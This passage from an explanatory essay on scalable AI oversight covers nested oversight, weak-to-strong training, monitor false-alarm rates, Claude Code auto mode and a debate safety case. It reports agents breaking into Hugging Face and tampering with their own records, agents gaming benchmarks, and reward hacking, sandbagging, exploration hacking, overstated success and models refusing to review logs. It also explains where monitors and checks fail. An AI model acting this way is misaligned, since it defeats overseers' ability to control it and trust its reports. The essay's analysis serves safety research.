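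Debate had the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. Debate's slopes are more encouraging than its success rate. Judges got better with general ability, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, probably because both sides become more persuasive together. On one of the four question sets, however, the judges hardly improved either, and each set had only 20 questions.

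Oversight can be weak even when opponents gain little from being more capable. In Wargames, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weak ones, yet the guard's estimated chance of success is lower than in the other three games, which implies that guards started from a poor position. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good protocol should favour the guard from the outset and also let it do better as it becomes more capable.

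### Many small steps

If the capability gap is too wide for a guard to oversee a model directly, an operator could try nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the guard for the next, and so on up to the model the operator wants to use. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

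Suppose the target model is 400 points above the best model the operator trusts, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game favours the guard by 400 points, so that a guard facing an opponent of equal general ability wins 91% of the time. The formula of Engels and colleagues then gives these results:

| Steps | Opponent's lead in ability at each step | Guard's remaining advantage | Each step succeeds | All steps succeed |
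|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

With a single step, the opponent's lead cancels the guard's advantage, leaving a 50% chance of success. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the chance of success at each step to 76%, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. A third step raises it by only six more points, which is too little to offset the added chance of failure. Even very small steps each fail at least 9% of the time, because this guard loses that often to an equal opponent, so with enough steps at least one is likely to fail.

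Nesting helps more when the gap is wider. If the target is 800 points ahead and the guard's advantage is still 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps succeed 33%. That is still well below the 58% possible with a 400-point gap, so nesting slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

If the guard has no built-in advantage, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed. Across a 400-point gap, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case, when both lines have a slope of one. An operator therefore has to know whether the game favours the guard before deciding how many models to put in between.

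Risk also builds up if the operator repeats the whole process for every new generation of models. If each round fails with probability p, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

log(½) ÷ log(1 − p) rounds

This takes about 69 rounds at a failure rate of 1%, fewer than seven at 10%, and fewer than two at 42%, the failure rate of the best plan in the table. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

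Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or reduce them. If the same blind spots cause failures at every level, the failures will tend to coincide, and the whole chain may succeed more often than the table suggests. But a model that passes its check with a hidden fault may be a bad overseer for the next one, and the calculation doesn't account for overseers that are only partly trustworthy.

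### How far the estimates carry over

The tested models' Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The estimates in the first table extend straight lines beyond the data, on the assumption that ratings neither level off nor jump. If a model suddenly gained an ability that mattered in one of these games, a line fitted to weaker models would not predict the change.

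The study also used models available in early 2025, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, and the researchers only prompted them to act as opponents. Training can make models much more convincing, as it did for the debaters and consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' study, so an opponent trained to win might have a steeper line than one only told to try. Arena ratings are also a rough measure, because they partly reflect which answers people like.

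The games are simplified. Models of all abilities used much the same strategies in Wargames, and Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. The flat line may therefore be a result of the role-play, and poor evidence of how hard a capable system would be to contain. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their programs worked as required, but the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot. The programs were short, and people would often have found the flaws obvious.

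The numbers are still not useful as forecasts. The method is more useful, because an operator could measure both lines for current models on the actual task, such as reviewing economic reports, and see which is steeper. But this requires cases where someone knows whether the guard was right, and those run out as the overseen model moves beyond what experts can check.

### When errors carry forward

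Iterated amplification also moves up in stages, and it raises a similar worry about honest mistakes. The model learns from answers that a human worked out with its help. If the model gives the human a wrong answer and the human relies on it, the next version learns to repeat the mistake and may give it to the human again.

Christiano and colleagues compare iterated amplification to expert iteration, a method in which a game-playing program learns to imitate its own slower and more careful analysis. The main difference is that iterated amplification uses no external reward. A Go program that learns a bad habit will lose games, and those losses push it to improve, but iterated amplification has no outside signal to show that an answer was wrong.

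Whether mistakes grow depends on how many the human catches. Suppose every question splits into five parts, all of which must be right, and the model M gets 2% of the parts wrong. If the human accepts all of M's answers, about 10% of the combined answers will be wrong. If M then learns to give these combined answers by itself, and they become the parts of larger questions, about 40% of the answers to the larger questions will be wrong.

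If the human instead catches and corrects four out of five wrong parts, the error rate stays at about 2% in every round. The rate grows if the human catches fewer and shrinks if the human catches more. With 20 parts per question, the human would have to catch 19 out of 20 wrong parts to keep the rate steady. The official reviewing the report on quantitative easing could perhaps do this for simple questions about tables, but the questions get harder in each round, and the official doesn't get better at answering them.

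This simple model is one way to answer a question that Leike and colleagues left open about recursive reward modelling, which is whether early mistakes cause larger ones or die out. It does not allow for an answer that is still correct when one part is wrong, as it would be if it rested on several independent pieces of evidence. It also assumes that M copies its teacher exactly, when a trained model could be worse or better than the answers it learned from.

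*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a safeguard in which a human inspects a model with that model's own help whenever the training target changes. This can catch faults that the human can recognise with the model's help. But because the human relies on the model being inspected, a mistake the model can't detect in its own work is likely to get through.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

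Experiments on weak-to-strong training test both small steps and wide gaps more directly. Burns and colleagues ran the best-known ones in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family that are now mainly of historical interest. Their best-remembered result, that the student recovered about half of the performance gap, came from language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. On those tasks, the share recovered even rose as the student got larger.

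The other two tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. The third task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, as RLHF reward models do. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This task most resembles real oversight, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

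Even if a student recovers the same percentage of the gap, its shortfall grows as the gap widens. A student that recovers half the gap ends up 5 points below its potential when the gap is 10 points, and 20 points below when the gap is 40.

Burns and colleagues also tried crossing the gap in small steps. They placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, and trained each model on the labels of the one before it. This helped considerably on chess, especially for the largest students, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences. The pattern makes sense, because small steps can't do much unless a narrower gap improves the supervision, and chess was the task on which a wider gap had clearly reduced the share recovered.

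When the gap was wide, the student also learned its supervisor's mistakes. Its accuracy on preferences rose at first, then began to drop before it had seen every training example once. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed, worked better. For the widest gap, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With narrow gaps, the same change helped little or did harm.

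Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why real oversight could be harder than in their experiments. First, their student models had already been trained on human writing that showed good performance on these tasks, whereas a superhuman model would have no such examples of superhuman work. Second, a model that understands people well may be able to imitate human errors easily, whereas their large students were surprisingly bad at copying the errors of small models.

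### What has changed by 2026

Later work also finds that the size of the gap matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found much larger improvements when a student with seven billion parameters had a supervisor of the same size than when its supervisor had 1.5 billion. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still do worse than students trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the student faces material unlike what the supervisor learned from. To address this, it uses a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are trustworthy.

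More supervision doesn't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows mathematically that in some conditions the student outperforms its supervisor only if the number of weak labels lies within a certain range. With too many, the student loses this advantage, as researchers have also observed in trained language models. In other conditions, more labels help if the student is large enough. An operator would have to know which case applied to decide how many labels to use.

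In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics, but only 47% on code. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial with one method and a simple way of scoring, but it also says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

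Some agents found ways around the task. In mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and had the student choose whichever answer was most common. The researchers disqualified such entries. A less obvious problem is that every agent could submit its ideas to a server and get back the share of the gap recovered, which can only be calculated with correct labels. The 97% is therefore what a weak supervisor's labels can achieve after someone has used correct answers to find the right method. For work that nobody can judge, an operator would have to choose a method on easier tasks and hope that it carries over, which the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show is uncertain.

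### How long better graders may help

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification. According to the summary in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help up to the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A combination might do better if its parts fail for different reasons.

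A few model generations may pass quickly. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Fast progress is especially a problem for nested oversight, which needs a series of models that are each only slightly stronger than the last, and enough time to check each one before it is used to oversee the next. In a December UK AISI study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than expected.

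According to Patel, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while AI progress accelerates. People would then have to judge that solution when the gap between them and the systems proposing it was growing fastest.

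## When does oversight cost too much or arrive too late?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

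In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading because there were too many transcripts for people to read. If the average transcript was five million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one and 160 working years to read them all. Over six days they used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. They say the investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI, but they also call their AI analysts "often-unreliable".

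The oversight took human time as well as computation, since the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The report came out on August 26, six weeks after the period it covered, too late to stop anything. Oversight also produces false alarms, and someone has to work out that they are false. An operator who reduces computation, human time, delay or false alarms often increases one of the others.

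### Checking the AI analysts

The researchers could most easily test their analysts on questions with verifiable answers. To check whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst search for the action that produced each one. The analyst found 93 of the actions and a likely author for six of the other seven messages, which suggested that few relevant transcripts were missing.

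An earlier test of the same kind exposed a serious gap, when the researchers had only about 285 transcripts. An analyst could trace just three of 15 messages about the attack, while a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. The analyst had missed half of the messages it could have traced, but it was right that most of the data were absent, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them with a method built largely by AI. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

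Judgements about behaviour were harder to verify. The researchers searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model rated each example it found from 1 to 5. Analysts then read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the others, and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

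Some errors surfaced only late in the process. One analyst had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a harmful change to a program in harmless terms, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying.

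The review was not independent, because both analysts were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice their analysts lying, but aren't confident they would have detected it. They believe a person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

### When most alarms are false

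The investigation prompted a more systematic test, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The researchers asked five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find the cases of misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in a METR collection of agent logs. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, and the researchers kept the original instructions instead of trying to persuade them.

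The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent logs. Researchers created most of the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning, so real cases might look different. The test also scored the auditors against human labels, so it couldn't reveal misbehaviour that both the people and the auditors had missed.

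A 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when misbehaviour is uncommon. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them. Suppose an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate reviews 10,000 such sessions, 200 of them bad, and catches 98% of the bad ones. It correctly flags 196 sessions and wrongly flags 490, so only 29% of its alerts are real. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches by Hall and Thompson's auditors, which is a somewhat better ratio.

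The ratio gets much worse when an operator monitors individual actions, since nearly all of them are harmless. If b is the share of actions that are bad, c the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 100 of one million actions are bad, and a monitor catches 98% of bad actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce 98 real catches and 9,999 false alarms, so about one alert in a hundred would be real. A perfect catch rate would add only two real catches. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless actions, which is roughly the rate at which bad actions occur.

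Suppose a large company's agents take the million actions in one day, and a person needs five minutes to investigate each alert. The company would need about 105 people working eight hours a day. With 100 people, false alarms would take up so much time that reviewers would fall behind by about 500 alerts a day, and after 20 days a new alert would wait a full day for review.

If a second monitor with the same error rates checked every alert, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 96 real catches and 100 false alarms would remain. But AI judges often make the same mistakes. If the same features misled both monitors in half of the false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

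Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An operator can correct a total for false alarms without knowing which alerts are false:

true rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (c − f)

In the example with 10,000 sessions, the auditor flags 6.86%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.93 gives the true rate of 2%. This works only if the false-alarm rate is accurate. If the auditor really flagged 6% of harmless sessions and the operator still assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 3%, one and a half times the true rate. Operators therefore still need people to label some logs carefully to measure the false-alarm rate, though far fewer than if they reviewed every alert.

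### Before the action or after it

A check can prevent harm only if it finishes before the action takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", automatic checks replace most of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions must wait for a check.

Actions that only read or search files run immediately. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because checking them would slow down routine work and people can review them later in version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, must first pass a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. When the agent gives part of a job to another agent, the classifier can block the work before it starts. When the results come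 back, it can only attach a warning, because the work is already done.

The classifier works in two stages to save time. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons first. Suppose the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the slower check takes five. If the filter flags 8.5% of actions, the average delay is about 0.7 seconds, and checking 1,000 actions adds about 12 minutes. Running the slower check on every action would add 83 minutes, and a one-minute debate over each would add nearly 17 hours.

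By Anthropic's own count, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 taken by its employees' agents. The slower check reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the slower check could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

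How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on how the system responds to it. If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a false alarm, a job with 1,000 harmless actions would almost certainly trigger at least one. Few long jobs would finish if each false alarm ended the job. Claude Code instead tells the agent to look for a safer way, and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

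Some errors are found only after the action is taken. If the official publishes the report on quantitative easing, a reader may discover months later that page 61 counts a country twice. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati make an agent more cautious each time someone observes harm. They prove that the long-run average rate of harm will not exceed the operator's target, and in their tests on programming and text-based games, the measured rates closely matched the target. But a target of 1% still permits 100 harmful actions in 10,000, and one of those could delete a database that has no backup. The guarantee is therefore useful for small, repeated harms, but an irreversible action needs to be checked before the agent takes it.

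### What people do with hundreds of requests

Asking a person before every risky action may be less safe than it seems. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article by the company gave a figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

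To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

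Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone, because the testers missed nearly everything that auto mode missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users might pay more attention. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. It is harder to attribute the fall from 17% to 5% to the artificial setting, unless the people who reached 50 requests differed from the others. The fall fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, and automation bias may add to the problem.

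Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and an outside test was much less favourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes this test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%), and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed (20%).

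The two tests measure different abilities. Anthropic's testers saw an obviously dangerous command, while many of the outside researchers' cases depended on what a vague instruction had authorised. Anthropic also found its classifier weakest on cases of that kind. The outside test used an earlier model, and another AI model labelled the actions with some human checking, so some of the labels may be wrong. Neither test compared auto mode with a person who had time to read each command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that users review important changes to live systems themselves.

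### What deadlines do to slow checks

Suppose a ministry plans to publish the report on quantitative easing on Friday, and a full review would delay it by three days, at $10,000 a day. The report has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, which would cost $1 million if published, and the review would catch half of such errors. The review would therefore prevent an expected loss of $25,000 (0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million) but cost $30,000 in delay, so an official who considers only these costs will skip it. If the same review delayed publication by only one day, it would cost $10,000 and be worth doing. Making a check faster can therefore matter as much as making it more accurate.

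In practice, decision-makers are probably even more biased against slow checks, because the delay is certain and everyone notices it, while nobody sees the errors that the checks prevent. Other people may also bear much of the harm if the report is wrong.

Users of coding agents sometimes give up permission checks that slow them down. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from approval requests was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. Requiring people to approve every action may therefore lead them to switch off the checks entirely.

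The commercial incentive to drop manual approval is large. Among business customers, people who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that kept manual approval would produce a fifth less than a competitor that used auto mode. Some of the difference may come from which users chose to switch.

Lack of time can also make a check miss problems. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and on that first visit they often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for a given behaviour. They returned twice, with more data and higher compute limits, and substantially revised their report each time. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully tampered with their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

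In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that leading AI models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes independent auditing difficult. An audit that takes months may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Paying for work that is easy to check

Another way to save a reviewer's time is to train the model to produce work that is easier to check, but the model may then get fewer answers right. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. Its solutions also became easier for people to check in limited time, but it gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

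Whether clearer work justifies a loss of accuracy depends on how many more errors it exposes. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but writes so obscurely that a reviewer catches only 2 of its 10 errors. A clearer model answers 86 correctly, and the reviewer catches 12 of its 14 errors. If the reviewer never rejects a right answer, 92% of the first model's accepted answers are right (90 of 98), compared with 98% of the clearer model's (86 of 88). An operator who mainly wants to avoid acting on wrong answers should prefer the clearer model, but the more accurate model is better for one who can easily check answers another way.

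*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking by splitting the work between two models. One model solves the problem and is not trained further. A second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form a verifier can check. In theory, the training game settles where the translator's rewrite is both faithful to the solution and easy to check. In the experiments, solutions became clearer and the system did not become less accurate.

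The translator adds computation, and nobody has yet measured how much time its rewriting saves human reviewers or how much it improves their accuracy. The paper also suggests that a simpler change, letting the model reason before writing its proof, could have reduced the tax. The model did not do this in the ordinary version of the game, which might also have lowered its accuracy.

A clearer version also helps only if it keeps the mistakes in the original. If a translator silently replaced the table on page 61 with a plausible one, the official could check the new table and approve a conclusion that still depended on the old one.

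### Using less human judgement

Defenders of debate reply that the judge doesn't need to read much. Elasky and colleagues found that, on programs and puzzles, a single critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate at a lower cost.

There is also a theoretical limit on how much a judge must read when a full debate is necessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect to reach the correct verdict. If a circuit of s elementary logical operations can compute the answer, then

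bits the judge must inspect ≤ log₂ s + 3

A judge needs to inspect about 23 bits to decide a debate over a computation with a million operations, and about 33 bits for one with a billion. The number grows slowly because debaters can keep narrowing their dispute. More generally, debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which a judge needs to inspect a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

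This can't be improved much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an answer depends on every bit of a question, the number of bits the judge inspects must also grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. Even a slightly stronger lower bound would be hard to prove. By the formula above, proving that some efficiently solvable problem of length n requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for it has at least 8n operations, which would be a new result in complexity theory.

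A judgement that takes only one bit to record can still take a lot of work. For example, an economist could need a week to decide whether two countries' inflation figures are comparable. The formal model that Li and colleagues use treats human judgement as a function that returns 0 or 1 for any question, so a hard question counts the same as an easy one. Their limit, described earlier, also counts judgements that a debater only predicts. The judge may therefore have little to read only because the debaters have learned to predict human judgement well, and people would have to supply the examples for that training.

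An operator can also save people's time by asking for their judgement only at risky moments. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a person who each make a choice at every step. The agent either acts by itself or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only when the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

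The main theorem gives a condition under which more independence for the agent can't harm the person. It assumes that the payoffs share a common part:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's choices

person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's choices

Suppose the agent benefits when it stops asking in some situation. Its own extra term hasn't changed, so the whole benefit must come from a rise in Φ, which the person shares. The person gains too, unless the term in their payoff that depends on the agent's choices falls by more than Φ rises. Overman and Bayati rule out this exception by assuming that asking is a burden. They treat both assumptions as requirements for the system's designer, and don't expect them to hold automatically.

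In a simple simulation, an agent's usual route across a grid passed through lava. The simulated person didn't know where the agent was going and could only choose at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask, and the person to oversee, near the lava but not elsewhere, and the agent reached its goal without entering the lava. In a more realistic test, one language model used simulated tools, such as smart locks and trading accounts, and another played the person. Training reduced safety violations here too, but a model playing the overseer doesn't get tired or impatient as a person would.

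Fewer requests could make each review more careful, though perhaps not careful enough. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and it requests approval for 50 actions, including 16 of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer caught 17% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they would stop about three. A reviewer who had to check all 1,000 actions, and whose catch rate fell from 17% to 5% after the first 50, would stop about one.

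Selective oversight also depends on the agent knowing when to ask. An agent that doesn't realise it has counted a country twice has no reason to ask about page 61. Overman and Bayati give the person no way to intervene when the agent decides to act alone, because they want to study what makes the agent defer.

Random checks don't depend on the agent asking. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from the economics of law enforcement, where misconduct doesn't pay if

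probability of punishment × size of penalty > gain from misconduct

If a developer checks 1% of actions and always recognises misconduct when it checks, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain from misconduct to deter it. Fines that large may be impossible to collect from people, but a developer can write any penalty into an AI agent's training objective. Rare checks can then deter misconduct as long as the agent can't predict them and the evidence survives. If an agent can destroy the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend reducing what it gains from misconduct, for example by giving it credit for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible. Deterrence works only on violations the agent can recognise and choose to avoid, so random checks would still have to find honest mistakes one at a time.

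## What stays unchecked even when every verdict is correct?

Even if the judge never made a mistake and every verdict were free and arrived in time, a developer would still need an argument that correct verdicts lead to a safe AI system. In 2025, UK AISI outlined such an argument for the debate method as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, but the outline shows what must be true besides the verdicts being correct.

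The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in an offline data centre. Staff send it a question that would take a person a week or two to answer. The agent works on the question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The outline is mainly about the risk of sabotage, for example through faked data or a misleading experiment. A second copy of the model can't run code but discusses research plans with staff. It needs a separate safety case, because it could manipulate people, or they could come to rely on it too much.

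The developer trains the agent through debate, and then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

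A perfect judge mostly helps with the second claim. The others depend on what the agent tried during training, how it behaves afterwards and how much damage it could do.

### The premises behind the argument

The debate protocol has to be sound, meaning that good play leads to true answers. Nobody can check the agent's answers to hard questions against the truth, so UK AISI compares them with the output of an imaginary computation, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and apply human judgement to every line of the debate. M would take far too long to run, so a debate follows a single line and relies on strong debaters to choose the one that matters. Similarly, one game of Go is evidence of which player is better, although it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible moves. If obfuscated arguments can win, the debate and M will reach different answers, because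 M would expose the hidden flaw.

M could also be wrong even if every judgement in it is right. Suppose one part of the report on quantitative easing shows that the policy "worked" in 12 countries, in the sense of lowering interest rates. Another part shows that unemployment falls where the policy "works", in the sense of raising spending. An official who sees each claim separately can correctly accept both, but together they don't imply that unemployment fell in the 12 countries. UK AISI acknowledges that prover-estimator debate doesn't guard against such shifts in meaning. The institute hopes that a future protocol will combine it with cross-examination, which does guard against them by penalising debaters for inconsistency.

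Barnes and Christiano raised the opposite problem, that experts often know things they can't justify step by step. This would make debate less useful for research planning, which is part of what the agent is for.

The human input also has to be good. In the outline, a model that imitates human judges decides most debates, so people must not be consistently biased on the questions they judge, and the model must imitate them faithfully. If either condition fails, training rewards some wrong answers. Developers can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge accurately there may not do so on questions without known answers. UK AISI expects the premise that human input is good to be one of the hardest to establish.

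A perfect judge would solve the problem of unreliable human input but not the problem of exploration, because a judge can rule only on what the debaters present. If an agent knows of an excellent experiment for exposing dishonest models but never proposes it, training will never reinforce that proposal, even if the judge correctly assesses every experiment the agent does propose. Researchers call it "exploration hacking" when a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

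The developer therefore needs evidence that the agent isn't forgoing much reward. One proposed test freezes one debater and continues to train its opponent. If the opponent can't substantially reduce the frozen debater's reward, the frozen debater was probably playing close to its best. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming, only estimate how much reward the agent is forgoing. But UK AISI says nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind, and calls it a major gap. Even an agent that is trying its best might never learn the best strategy, because ordinary training can get stuck on a worse one.

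The agent also has to keep behaving well after training, when it meets new kinds of questions. In the outline, every action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. Without this continued training, the error rate could gradually rise as the work changed, and a model that had behaved well only to get through training could stop doing so. As an additional check, a version of the model trained to assess the final paper debates it several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

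### What makes a setting low-stakes?

Continued training corrects an error only after the agent has made it. That is acceptable in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, compared with the best available choice, and let k be the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

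For example, suppose an agent advises a team on which experiments to run. Each bad decision wastes at most $1,000, and the developer retrains the agent after every 100 decisions, so the team loses at most $100,000 before a correction, or 0.2% of a $50 million project. Now suppose the same agent can delete files, and the project's data exist in only one copy. A single decision can cost $50 million, and retraining the agent immediately afterwards won't bring the data back.

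Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an agent that always chooses well is roughly proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from mistakes the agent makes while learning. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The second term is the loss from errors that training doesn't remove, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In the best case, perfect verdicts would eliminate the second term, but the first would remain, so an agent with a perfect judge can still take one disastrous action before any verdict has corrected it.

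To defend the fourth claim, UK AISI pessimistically assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. The risk then depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance of sabotage in that run is about one in nine million if it takes ten bad actions, but 63% if it takes only one.

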